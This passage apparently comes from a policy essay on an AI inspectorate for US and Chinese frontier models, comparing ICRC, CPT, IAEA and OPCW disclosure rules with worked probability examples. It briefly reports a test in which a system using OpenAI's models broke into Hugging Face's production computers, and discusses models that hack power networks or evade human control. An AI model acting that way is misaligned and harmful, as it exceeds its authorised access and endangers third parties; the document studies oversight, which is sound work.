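Brauman describes the accusation of genocide as mainly a political tool to win support for Biafra's independence, though he finds it understandable given the atrocities Nigerian troops committed. An organisation that speaks out can therefore help one side without meaning to. An AI inspectorate would run the same risk, because a public finding against a Chinese model would be very useful to American companies and to officials who want tighter export controls.

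### Abu Ghraib

The ICRC's leaked report on Iraq records in unusual detail what private warnings did and did not achieve. In May 2003, two months after the invasion, the ICRC sent the American-led coalition a memorandum based on more than 200 allegations that its forces had ill-treated prisoners of war. In early July it sent a paper on about 50 allegations of ill-treatment in the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, at Baghdad airport. The army closed that section soon afterwards. Delegates then found that ill-treatment of these prisoners by military intelligence had fallen sharply and even stopped.

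In October 2003 ICRC delegates visited Abu Ghraib prison and found men held naked in bare concrete cells, in total darkness. They interrupted the visit and demanded an explanation. An intelligence officer told them this was "part of the process". The ICRC gave its findings to the commanders in November, and the army replied in late December. During those weeks guards went on abusing prisoners and took many of the photographs that later became notorious.

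In January 2004 a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave army investigators a disc of these photographs, and the army opened a criminal investigation almost at once. The ICRC delivered its full report in February. On 28 April the American network CBS broadcast some of the photographs, and the ICRC's report leaked in May.

Private persuasion appears to have worked within weeks at Camp Cropper but failed at Abu Ghraib, perhaps because the officers who heard the complaint there considered the treatment a proper part of interrogation. Darby also went to the authorities rather than the press, but he brought photographs, which nobody could dismiss as allegations. AI inspectors could likewise show a laboratory's engineers a recording of the model doing something dangerous.

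If the ICRC had gone public in the autumn of 2003, it might have spared some of the prisoners in the photographs. It might also have lost access to thousands of others across Iraq, including those for whom its earlier complaints had worked. Under the policy it adopted two years later, the ICRC has a greater responsibility when the public knows almost nothing of what its delegates have seen, as was the case then. Historians can credit the ICRC with its success at Camp Cropper only because somebody broke its confidentiality.

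### Myanmar

On 29 June 2007 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, publicly accused Myanmar's military government of major and repeated violations of humanitarian law. The army had forced thousands of prisoners to carry its supplies, and soldiers had killed civilians along the border with Thailand and destroyed their food. The ICRC said it had repeatedly raised these abuses in private and that the government had refused to discuss them seriously.

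It had little access left to lose, because it had stopped visiting prisons at the end of 2005, when the government insisted that members of a pro-government association accompany its delegates. It resumed full visits on its usual terms only in 2013, after a new government had begun political reforms. The condemnation may have delayed its return, but it came a year and a half after the visits had stopped.

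The condemnation did not end the abuse either. In 2011 Human Rights Watch documented that the army was still using convicts as porters. Myanmar is therefore weaker evidence than we might hope of what the ICRC loses by speaking publicly. A better test would be a case in which the ICRC denounced a government that still gave it full access, but its policy makes such cases rare.

### Complicity, legitimacy and deception

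Critics of the ICRC's silence make three charges that are easy to confuse. They say the ICRC can be complicit in abuse, can lend respectability to an abusive government, and can be fooled.

An organisation is complicit if its own work helps the abuser. MSF faced this risk in Misrata, Libya, in January 2012, when the authorities expected its doctors to treat torture victims so that interrogators could torture them again. MSF publicly denounced the torture. The ICRC, which was also visiting detainees in Libya, then issued a statement emphasising its presence in the prisons. Brauman reads this as an indirect criticism of MSF.

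The ICRC answers the charge of complicity by saying that it stays quiet for the detainees' sake, and only while private talks have a chance of helping them. This defence is reasonable for its conduct at Camp Cropper but weak for its silence in 1942, when private approaches had failed and the people in danger had little left to lose. AI inspectors could become complicit more directly. If they helped a laboratory fix ten small faults, and it then released the model with an eleventh, dangerous one, they would have helped make a dangerous product more attractive.

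An organisation can lend an abusive government legitimacy just by being seen to visit, even if it gives no practical help. The ICRC replies that a visit is never an endorsement, and its 2005 policy lets it say publicly when its dialogue with a government is going badly. Kellenberger also argued in 2004 that the ICRC's silence does little to protect abusive governments' reputations, because many campaigning organisations denounce them anyway.

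Kellenberger's argument would not work for unreleased AI models. Former prisoners, relatives and journalists can often describe a prison, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory can describe a model that only its staff have used. If the inspectors said nothing, the public might hear only the company's announcement that international experts had examined its system. The access agreement would need to forbid such announcements, or let the inspectors correct them.

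The ICRC has done more to answer the charge that it was deceived than to answer any other. Its delegates now insist on private interviews and repeat visits, which Rossel did not have. They must also be willing to leave when a government refuses these conditions, as the ICRC did in Myanmar. But silence makes deception harder to discover, because outsiders cannot check a report they have not read. An AI body could reduce this risk by having the evidence reviewed by a second team that had not dealt with the laboratory.

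### An invented example

The trade-off between access and pressure can be put in numbers. The figures below are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an inspector publishes everything she finds. Laboratories admit her in only 20% of cases, but fear of bad publicity makes them fix 60% of the faults she reports. Another inspector never publishes. Laboratories admit him in 80% of cases and fix 20% of the faults. If every laboratory has the same number of faults, and both inspectors find all of them wherever they are admitted, the share of all faults that gets fixed is:

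- publishing: 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%
- keeping silent: 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%

The silent inspector does better, even though laboratories take him much less seriously, because he gets into four times as many places. He therefore only has to be more than a quarter as persuasive as his colleague. If his repair rate fell below 15%, he would do worse, because 80% of 15% is 12%, which is his colleague's overall rate.

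A policy between silence and publication might do better than either. Suppose an inspector promised to stay silent for three months, then publish any serious fault that remained. If laboratories admitted her in 50% of cases and fixed 40% of the faults, she would get 20% of all faults fixed. But if fear of the deadline led laboratories to admit her in only 25% of cases, she would get 10% fixed, and promising silence would have worked better.

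Security researchers already use disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the maker about a flaw privately and normally publishes it after 90 days if the maker has not fixed it. Makers have fixed the great majority in time. But Project Zero can examine most of this software without anyone's permission, so a company that dislikes its deadlines can't shut it out. An inspector of unreleased models needs the developer's permission, so a developer that dislikes the deadline can refuse access.

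The calculation also assumes that faults are spread evenly across laboratories, but those that refuse an inspector who publishes may be the careless ones, with the most dangerous models. That would strengthen the case for silence if careless laboratories acted on private advice, which they may be the least likely to do. A percentage also gives every fault the same weight, but an inspector who persuaded laboratories to fix a hundred minor faults would have failed if she kept quiet about one that led to a catastrophe.

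### When should an inspector go public about a dangerous model?

The ICRC's four conditions for condemning a government concern the scale of the violations, the evidence, the failure of private efforts and the interests of the victims. Suppose AI inspectors find that an unreleased model can break into power networks without human help, and that the laboratory plans to publish the model's weights next week.

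The ICRC requires that violations be major, and repeated or likely to be repeated, before it condemns a party publicly. The laboratory has not yet done anything, and it cannot take the weights back once it has published them. For harm of this kind, the inspectorate would have to replace repetition with a test of how likely the harm is and how hard it would be to undo. It would still make sense to require repetition for lesser faults, such as a chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice, because there would be time to see whether the company responded.

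The condition on evidence fits AI better. The inspectors would see the model's behaviour themselves and could rerun the test, while a delegate who hears about a beating can do neither. But the inspectors would be predicting what might happen after release, rather than reporting something that has happened, as the delegate does. So they would need a threshold that everyone had agreed in advance and a second team to repeat the result.

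The ICRC's remaining conditions would need more revision. The ICRC speaks publicly only after private efforts have failed, and those efforts can take a long time. In Iraq, nine months passed between its first memorandum and its full report, but the inspectors in this example have a week. An AI body would need deadlines that depended on the danger, perhaps months if the faulty model was staying inside the laboratory and days if it was about to leave.

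Publicity must also serve the people whom the violations affect. For the ICRC, these are usually identifiable prisoners, who remain in the government's hands after the delegates leave and may suffer if it takes offence. The people at risk from the model are the public in many countries. A warning could help some of them protect themselves, for example by letting the operators of power networks disconnect vital equipment. Publicity could also hurt them by telling criminals which model to steal or by provoking the rival government into releasing its own model sooner. The inspectors would also have to consider that they might never see later models if the laboratory expelled them.

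With these changes, an AI inspectorate could issue a public warning when:

1. a model meets an agreed definition of serious danger, and the harm either is likely to recur or would be very hard to reverse;
2. the inspectors have seen the dangerous behaviour themselves, and a separate team has reproduced it;
3. the laboratory and the host government have had a fixed time to act, which the inspectors can shorten if release is imminent, and have not removed the danger;
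4. a warning would probably protect the public, in all countries, more than it would help attackers or cost in lost access.

The warning could name the model and the type of danger but leave out the method that exposed it. Even so, the ICRC holds that its responsibility is heavier when the public knows nothing, and this would be true of almost every serious finding about an unreleased model. An AI body that followed the same principle would probably have to speak sooner than the ICRC does.

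The 1942 meeting also suggests that nobody who holds office in the United States, China or the inspectorate's host country should have a vote on whether to issue a warning. Etter argued against the appeal while he was president of Switzerland, which had its own reasons not to provoke Germany. The American and Chinese governments would have to accept this rule before the first inspection, and accept that the inspectors might one day publicly warn against their most valuable model. Some laboratories that would admit a completely silent inspector might refuse one who reserved the right to issue such a warning.

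## Who is told the findings: persuading the inspected or reassuring the rival

An AI laboratory could repair every fault its inspectors found without the rival government learning anything. Premise 4 is that the inspection still somewhat reassures the rival. The analogy with the Red Cross is weakest here, because the ICRC keeps its findings private to persuade the authority it visits, and that authority's enemy is not involved in those discussions.

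For AI, the rival's confidence matters a great deal. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If inspectors report their findings about an American model only to Washington, Beijing has little reason to hold back a Chinese one.

### What other governments hear from the Red Cross

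The ICRC tells a prisoner's own government that he is in custody, but does not show it the report on his prison. A government that complains to the ICRC learns only slightly more. Under its 2005 policy, the ICRC does not forward complaints from governments outside the conflict. If it has already acted on the matter, it tells the complainant so, as far as it can. The complainant may therefore learn that the ICRC has taken up a problem, but not whether the allegation was true.

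The ICRC also considers giving evidence to investigators contrary to its neutrality, and an AI body that reported to Beijing on an American laboratory would be doing something similar. Other inspectorates do report to third parties, under rules that vary considerably.

### A committee that publishes when the state agrees

The Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) visits prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals much as the ICRC does. It is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. The Council's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (2002), a treaty first signed in 1987, requires the parties to let the committee into any place where a public authority holds people. The committee may interview detainees in private. It sends its report to the government concerned and keeps everything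 it has gathered confidential.

There are two exceptions. If the government asks for publication, the committee must publish the report with the government's comments. If the government fails to cooperate or refuses to improve the situation, the committee can make a public statement, provided it has heard the government's views and two-thirds of its members agree. Even after publishing a report, the committee can't give journalists any background information, according to the CPT's *Frequently asked questions*.

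Most governments do ask for publication. According to the country figures in the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026), the committee had sent about 520 reports to Council of Europe members by the end of 2025, and all but 23 were public. Twenty countries have authorised publication of all future reports in advance, most recently the United Kingdom and Latvia. A government that commits itself before a visit can't later publish only the flattering reports.

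Russia kept 23 of its 27 reports secret, as many as all other countries combined. The CPT's *Public statements* lists ten statements issued between 1992 and 2021, four of them on Russia. Russia ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe in March 2022 but remained bound by the torture convention until its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026 (CPT, 2026). The committee's president, Alan Mitchell, wrote that no independent outside body now monitors Russian prisons.

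Publication can also be slow. In October 2026 the committee published reports on its 2018 and 2021 visits to Türkiye. A rival government that waited five or eight years for a report on an AI model would learn nothing useful about the model's current danger.

The high publication rate probably makes the method look like a better precedent for AI than it is. Governments that publish prison reports freely could still keep AI reports confidential. A report on overcrowded cells embarrasses a government but contains little that a foreign army could use, whereas a report on a frontier model might contain a good deal.

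An AI body could also copy the committee's membership rules. Each party to the convention has one seat, and at the end of 2025 both Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have repeatedly fought each other, had a member. Members serve as individuals and must keep the committee's secrets even after they leave. Under the same rules, a Chinese expert could help approve a report on an American laboratory but would not be free to tell Beijing what it contained. Beijing might be somewhat reassured that its own citizen had seen the evidence, but Washington would worry that China's intelligence law could oblige the expert to talk.

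### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, reports to other governments but tries to separate its conclusions from the evidence behind them. Its standard agreement with countries that have given up nuclear weapons requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency tells the inspected country the results of its inspections. Every year its staff also report their findings to its 35-state Board of Governors, and the agency publishes a short statement of its conclusions.

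The wording of the agency's statement depends on how much the inspectors could see. For countries that grant the widest access, the agency may conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Where it has less access, its conclusion covers only the material the country has declared. The statement gives a rival the agency's conclusion and an indication of how far to rely on it, without revealing factory plans.

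If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it calls on it to comply and reports the breach to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The United States and China both sit on the board and can veto action by the Security Council. As recognised nuclear powers, they let the agency inspect only facilities it chooses from a list they provide, which excludes their weapons programmes. Iran, which agreed to much more inspection, has accused the agency of letting Iran's secrets reach its enemies.

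After a routine chemical weapons inspection, the OPCW team gives the inspected country its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours and a factual report within ten days. The head of the OPCW receives the report with the country's comments. Other members ordinarily receive only general reports on inspection results. If the head can't resolve a doubt with the inspected country, he or she informs the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states.

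The second rule applies to a challenge inspection, in which one member accuses another of cheating and requests an inspection of a particular place. The Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accuser may send an observer if the inspected country agrees. The final report goes to all members, including the accuser and the accused.

Of these arrangements, challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention come closest to what a worried rival would want, but no member requested one in the first 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal how it came by its suspicions, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

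Countries get something in return for joining these systems. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA supports the peaceful use of nuclear energy and the OPCW the peaceful use of chemistry, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications. China and the United States would gain least from this because they build their own AI.

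The main rules compare as follows.

| Inspecting body | The inspected party learns | Other states learn | The public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Findings and recommendations | Usually nothing about the findings; selected states may hear in confidence if private talks fail | That visits take place; rarely, that talks are going badly or that a party has broken the law |
| CPT | Full report | What the public learns | The report, if the state agrees; a public statement if the state will not cooperate or improve |
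| IAEA | Results of inspections | Conclusions, with more detail for the 35 states on the board | A yearly statement of conclusions |
| OPCW, routine inspection | Preliminary findings, then the report | General results; the Executive Council hears of unresolved doubts | General information |
| OPCW, challenge inspection | Preliminary findings, then the report | The final report | General information, unless the state agrees to more |

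An AI inspectorate could combine elements of these rules, for example by giving the laboratory a full technical report and the rival only a conclusion, as the IAEA does. The choice depends partly on how much the rival needs to know before its fears change.

### How much is silence worth?

Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit, such as a ban on keeping a model with certain hacking abilities, and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular American laboratory is breaking it. Inspectors catch 80% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of laboratories that comply.

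Suppose 1,000 laboratories look the same to Beijing, and 300 of them are breaking the limit. The inspectors catch 240 of those and miss 60. Of the 700 that comply, they wrongly accuse 35 and clear 665.

If the inspectors always tell Beijing the result, they report "nothing found" for 725 laboratories, of which 60 are in breach, so the chance of a breach falls from 30% to about 8%. They report "breach found" for 275, of which 240 are in breach, so the chance rises to about 87%.

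If the inspectors never tell Beijing anything, it doesn't learn from the visit which laboratories are in breach, and the chance stays at 30%. This is true even if the inspectors are superb and the laboratory has passed every test.

The ICRC's rule lies between these cases because it allows the ICRC to condemn a party publicly. Suppose the AI body condemned a quarter of the breaches it caught and never condemned anyone wrongly. It would name 60 laboratories and stay silent about 940, of which 240 would be in breach. Its silence about a laboratory would lower the chance that the laboratory was in breach only from 30% to about 26%.

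The result for other rates of condemnation follows in the same way.

| Share of detected breaches that the body condemns | Chance of a breach when it stays silent |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A quarter | 26% |
| Half | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 15% |
| All | 8% |

Condemning a quarter of the breaches it caught would be a high rate for a body modelled on the ICRC, which treats condemnation as exceptional. To halve Beijing's estimate, the inspectorate would have to condemn nearly three-quarters of them, and few laboratories would then trust it to keep its findings confidential.

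If reports are published at the state's request, as under the CPT's rule, Beijing can learn something from a missing report. If governments published every clean report and withheld every bad one, a missing report would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of a breach to 87%. But governments may have innocent reasons for secrecy. If they also withheld half of the clean reports, the estimate would rise to 42%. A government that inspectors had cleared would then look worse than before the visit unless it agreed to publication.

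No honest reporting rule can reassure the rival every time. In the example, some reports lower Beijing's estimate to 8% and others raise it to 87%, and weighted by their likelihood they average to the original 30%. A government that agrees to report therefore risks a bad report, but the chance is only 5% if its laboratory is complying, compared with 80% if it is cheating. Agreeing to the reporting rule in advance should therefore lower Beijing's suspicion a little before the inspectors arrive.

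The calculation depends heavily on the quality of the inspection. If the inspectors caught only 40% of breaches, perhaps because the laboratory showed them the wrong model, "nothing found" would lower the chance to 21%. A condemning body with good inspectors would do about as well if it spoke out about half the breaches it detected.

### Could a silent inspector still reassure the rival?

An important objection to the 30% figure is that it concerns whether the laboratory was in breach when the inspectors arrived, but Beijing cares more about whether the breach continues after they leave. If private persuasion works, the danger falls even when nobody reports it.

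Suppose laboratories privately end half of the breaches that inspectors catch. In the example, that would be 120 of the original 300, leaving 180 out of 1,000 in breach. The chance that a given laboratory is still breaking the rule would fall to 18%, even if Beijing received no report on it. Fear of being caught might also deter some breaches before the inspectors arrived.

Premise 4 therefore depends partly on premise 3, the claim that findings given in private change conduct. To revise its estimate to 18%, Beijing would have to know roughly how many breaches the inspectors caught and how many the laboratories ended. Totals for all laboratories might be enough, if they did not reveal individual results.

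The body could also say publicly whether it had received the access it asked for. If it had, Beijing would know that the inspectors had examined the right model for long enough, though not what they had found. The ICRC already allows itself a milder form of disclosure when it announces that its dialogue with a party is going badly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that in nuclear inspections, states may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a breach.

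Telling the rival whether inspectors got the access they needed has some value, because a cheating laboratory is more likely to obstruct them. But if honest laboratories also obstruct inspectors, to protect trade secrets or military work, the rival will learn much less from a refusal.

### One dangerous model under four sets of rules

The consequences of a reporting rule are clearest when the findings are bad. Suppose inspectors at an American laboratory find that an unreleased model can break into power networks and other critical systems without human help. The same could happen in China, with the roles reversed.

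Real models have already come close enough to make this plausible. Some have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). In the summer of 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the production computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

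Under the ICRC's rules, the inspectors would tell the laboratory and the American government, who could lock down the weights, remove the ability or cancel the release. The inspectors would not tell operators of power networks in China, nor those in Europe or America, who would find out only if Washington chose to warn them. If private persuasion failed, the inspectors could quietly ask another government to intervene, and eventually speak publicly.

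The American government could also exploit the news, because this report, unlike one on beatings in prisons, would reveal that a company within its jurisdiction has a weapon. Its intelligence agencies might want to keep the ability and use it. The inspectors would then have helped one side of the rivalry they were supposed to calm. Under the ICRC's usual terms, the report could go to any part of the executive that had to act on it, so the access agreement would need to bar intelligence and military agencies from using it for attacks.

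Under the CPT's rules, Washington would again hear the findings first. The committee may give a government urgent observations immediately, before writing a report. Its formal procedure is much slower. The committee finished a visit to Azerbaijan on 3 October 2025 and says it adopted the report in March 2026.

Washington would probably wait until the laboratory had dealt with the problem before asking for publication. If Washington refused to act, two-thirds of the committee could vote for a public statement, which would warn network operators everywhere but also alert criminals. The convention protects personal data in published reports, but an AI agreement would also have to keep details of the attack out of anything published.

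Under the IAEA's rules, the case would go to a board on which Beijing has a seat, but only if the model broke an agreed rule. Beijing could then tell its network operators to disconnect vulnerable equipment. It could also try to steal the model or hurry to build a similar one. The board's other members would learn of the danger at the same time, and with 35 governments involved, somebody would probably leak the news.

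The IAEA checks whether countries comply with agreements on what they may do with their nuclear material, but no treaty forbids companies from training a model with hacking abilities. Without an agreed rule, the inspectors could report a frightening ability, but the board could not call it a breach.

Under the OPCW's rules for routine inspections, Washington and the head of the organisation would learn the facts, and the Executive Council would hear if doubts remained. A challenge inspection would inform Beijing much faster, because the team must deliver its preliminary findings within 72 hours of finishing, and these go to the accuser as well as the accused. But Beijing would first have to suspect the right laboratory, and an unreleased model may leave no outward sign until someone uses it.

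None of these rules distinguishes people who need to defend themselves from people who want to attack. For some findings, a narrower warning could do this. If the model broke into networks by exploiting particular flaws in widely used software, the inspectors could describe the flaws to the software's makers without mentioning the model or the laboratory. The makers would then fix the software for users in every country, including China. This would not help if the model could easily find new flaws, and a skilled observer might guess where a sudden batch of warnings had come from.

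Warning the rival government might also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. American and Chinese security experts have warned that a country hit by an AI system's military cyberattack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A government that already knew the model existed would have one more explanation to consider before it retaliated.

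Washington and Beijing may soon have a way to send such a warning. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 the two governments proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group to oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. It also proposes adapting existing military channels, such as the Defense Telephone Link, and holding consultations and a review after an incident.

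These channels are for governments, so an inspectorate could not rely on its findings being sent through them. The American government would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a model that had not yet caused an incident. An access agreement could require the government to tell Beijing above a certain level of danger, but the inspectors would need permission to warn Beijing themselves if the government did not.

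### Letting the rival check for itself

Verification researchers have looked for ways to share a finding with a rival while revealing little of the evidence behind it. Lawfare describes a cryptographic method in which a government runs an agreed program on its private data, then shows its rival the result and proof that it used the right program and data, without revealing the data.

With AI, an American laboratory might run a test that the Chinese government had approved. The government would receive an attestation, a short statement signed by a person or a machine, confirming that the laboratory ran the test and got a stated result. It would not need to see the model's weights or trust the laboratory's account.

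Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese, American and other researchers convened by the Safe AI Forum, published a broader proposal on 24 November 2026. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and want China and the United States to develop the tools through research that both trust. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

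The terms correspond broadly to three things a rival might rely on: human inspectors, mathematical or technical proof, and the chips and data centres that run the models. Other work on verification roughly shows what each would disclose.

When people carry out the oversight, the overseer usually learns the most. An inspector might see a model's answers and interview the engineers, then give the rival state only a conclusion. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their methods. Whistleblowers' disclosures would be narrow in scope and not public. These methods need no new technology, but their reliability depends on whether people tell the truth and how many help conceal a violation.

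Proof-based methods could let the rival learn only an agreed result. Dong also suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model a system ran, which tools it used and what it did, and she does not want the developer alone to hold them. If an inspectorate held the records, it could use them to investigate an accident. But they would reveal a great deal about a company's work, so the parties would have to decide who could open them and when.

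Infrastructure-based methods use the chips and data centres to check what computation was run. They can reassure a rival that a data centre did what its owner declared, or that nobody ran a forbidden training job there. They can't show alone that a model is safe, but they can help establish that the laboratory tested the same model it later used.

Baker and colleagues surveyed the options in more detail, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. They considered rules for work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. One such rule would require developers to test how much frontier models would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the models widely.

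A country would have to show two things to prove that it was keeping such a rule. The first is that its declared work complies, which means that it trained the models as it said and that the test results are genuine. The second is that it has no undeclared work, in known or hidden data centres. An inspector who tests a single model for dangerous behaviour checks only part of the first.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Chips with built-in security features could record traces of their activity. Two more layers would use separate devices, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The technical records would be analysed confidentially, in some cases on small computer clusters that both countries had secured,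 and the rival would learn whether the records matched the declaration.

Intelligence agencies are the exception to this pattern of limited disclosure. A government that spies on a laboratory may learn far more than an agreement entitles it to know, but it has difficulty proving what it found to anyone else without exposing its sources. Spying may also not require the other country's consent, so both governments will presumably do it whatever the inspectorate does.

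*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), another survey, is more optimistic about timing. Although it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. Rules on AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that countries could probably evade the hardware checks until there has been substantial progress, though methods that depend on people could provide some assurance sooner.

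The two surveys are compatible. A few years of serious work might produce the progress Baker and colleagues consider necessary, but the money and the political decisions would have to come first. There is some pressure for both. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

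Better hardware would not settle what to test. Scher and Thiergart describe protected computing environments that run only code both parties have approved and show neither party the other's sensitive data. They think countries may still be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage. In the earlier example, the agreed test had an 80% chance of catching a breach, and perfect proof that the laboratory had run it would not raise that chance to 100%.

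Cryptography also doesn't make a bad result less worrying. If Beijing receives an attestation that the model failed a safety test because it could break into power networks, it learns the most alarming fact in the report without seeing the model's weights. An American laboratory that could run the test privately first might send Beijing only the passes. Beijing would then treat a missing attestation as a probable failure, as it would an unpublished report, so the laboratory would have to commit in advance to disclosing the result.

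Countries not ready for that could begin by exchanging test methods. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the United States and China share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Each government would keep its results to itself. The exchange would not show that either country's models were safe, but if the two later exchanged attestations, they would already know what each test measured.

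### Private first, then a verdict

An inspectorate could also report in two stages. It would first give its findings to the laboratory and the host government in private, and allow a fixed time for repairs. Then it would test the model again and tell the rival whether it had found an unresolved breach. The first stage follows the ICRC's practice, and the second is closer to the IAEA's.

In the numerical example, suppose again that laboratories end half of the 240 breaches that the inspectors catch, and that the second test correctly identifies these repairs and clears all 35 false alarms. The inspectors would report 120 unresolved breaches and give the other 880 laboratories a clean result. Of those 880, 60 would have a breach the inspectors had missed. The chance of a breach after a clean result would be about 7%, slightly lower than when the inspectors reported everything at once.

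The number of alarming reports would fall from 275 to 120. Laboratories would have a strong reason to make repairs before the deadline, and those that had done nothing wrong would have time to correct a mistake. The rival would still get a useful answer. The inspectors could also withhold technical details from the rival at both stages.

The main drawback is that the rival would know nothing during the repair period, when the danger might be greatest. As with public warnings, the period would have to be shorter for a more dangerous model, and the inspectors would need to alert the makers of vulnerable software immediately.

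The laboratory would also be accepting a different promise from the ICRC's. The ICRC can keep quiet to preserve its access, but under the two-stage rule the inspectors would have to report an unresolved breach to the rival, even if they expected the laboratory to shut them out afterwards. If they could make exceptions, the rival could not tell whether a clean result meant that they had found nothing or that they were protecting their next visit.

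## Neutrality: who could stand between the United States and China

A clean result reassures Beijing only if Beijing trusts the people who issued it, and Washington will not admit anyone it suspects of working for Beijing. Premise 5 is that both governments could accept the same inspector as neutral. Both sides have accepted the ICRC as neutral in many wars, but it has advantages that a new body would lack. Other inspectorates with reasonable claims to neutrality have lost the trust of the countries they inspected.

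### Neutral, impartial, independent and competent

The ICRC distinguishes three principles that people often treat as one. Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict or in a political, racial, religious or ideological controversy, and not doing anything others might see as taking sides. Impartiality means not discriminating against anyone and letting only people's needs guide the work. Independence means freedom from pressure by states, international organisations or anyone else.

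An AI inspectorate would be neutral if it stayed out of disputes such as the one over chip exports. It would be impartial if it graded the same fault the same way in Shanghai and California. It would be independent if neither government could give it orders or close it by withholding money.

A body can have one of these qualities without the others. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its staff may have graded both fairly, but CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Beijing would not accept CAISI as a neutral inspector, however careful its tests were.

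An AI inspector also needs a fourth quality, competence. Many countries can train prison doctors or water engineers, but few people can find a dangerous ability hidden in a frontier model. Most of them work in the United States, China or Britain, and many have worked for the laboratories they would inspect. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials defend such ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

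The inspectors would need to be good at testing in both English and Chinese. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a model's safeguards may work differently in different languages. A country with no AI industry could offer inspectors with no stake in the rivalry, but they would be more likely to miss something.

### Why governments believe the Red Cross

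No foreign government can appoint anyone to the ICRC's governing body. According to the ICRC's *The Assembly*, that body consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose new members themselves. Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, which give the ICRC its role. A government deciding whether to admit ICRC delegates can look at how they have treated other governments since the organisation was founded in 1863.

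Swiss control keeps the great powers out, but it can bring the ICRC too close to Switzerland's elite, as when the Swiss president argued against the appeal of 1942. Forsythe (2024), in *The Contemporary ICRC and Its Critics*, describes a more recent quarrel. In 2014 Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president and formerly a senior Swiss diplomat, became a trustee of the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders. The ICRC did not announce the appointment. Thierry Germond, who had worked for the ICRC for 35 years, made it public in 2015 and complained that it violated the organisation's neutrality and independence. He also objected to the ICRC's close relationship with the Swiss foreign ministry.

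In December 2016 a group of former officials sent Maurer a similar letter with 44 signatures. Maurer argued that the forum let him talk to people who could affect humanitarian work, and one senior official dismissed the affair as nonsense. Forsythe thinks the critics raised important points, though not all equally valid. An AI inspectorate whose director sat on a board with the heads of American technology companies would face the same complaint, and the complaint would be more justified.

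The ICRC also depends heavily on governments for money. Its *Annual Report 2025 Overview* lists contributions of 1.76 billion Swiss francs, with 84% from governments and the European Commission and 13% from private and other public sources. The United States has been the largest donor. In Swissinfo's *No immediate US threat to ICRC funding*, ICRC director-general Pierre Krähenbühl put the American share at 25% of the budget. Switzerland's regular payments for 2025, as Swissinfo reported them, come to roughly 8% of the year's contributions.

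Contributions to the ICRC fell by almost 15% in 2025, and it cut its 2026 budget by 17%, to 1.8 billion francs. Devex's *The Red Cross is losing thousands of jobs* attributes the cuts to reduced funding from donors including the United States, Britain and Germany. According to Reuters' *US pledges over $200 million in aid to Red Cross agencies* (2026), the American pledge in July was for the ICRC and the international federation of Red Cross societies together. Even if the ICRC received $200 million of it, that would cover only about 9% of the year's budget.

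Some of the ICRC's rules limit its donors' influence. It refuses money that comes with very narrow instructions on how to spend it, and it keeps reserves to cover a few months of operations. In 2025 a record 32% of its funding came with no instructions. It has also severely criticised its largest donor, the United States, in its report on the CIA's prisons.

China would still be unlikely to accept an AI inspectorate that got a quarter of its money from Washington. It would be safer for both governments to pay equal amounts several years in advance, so that neither could punish the inspectors for an unwelcome report by stopping its next payment.

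### Iraq and Iran

The United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them. This gave UNSCOM skills that the UN did not have, but also made it easy for intelligence agencies to infiltrate.

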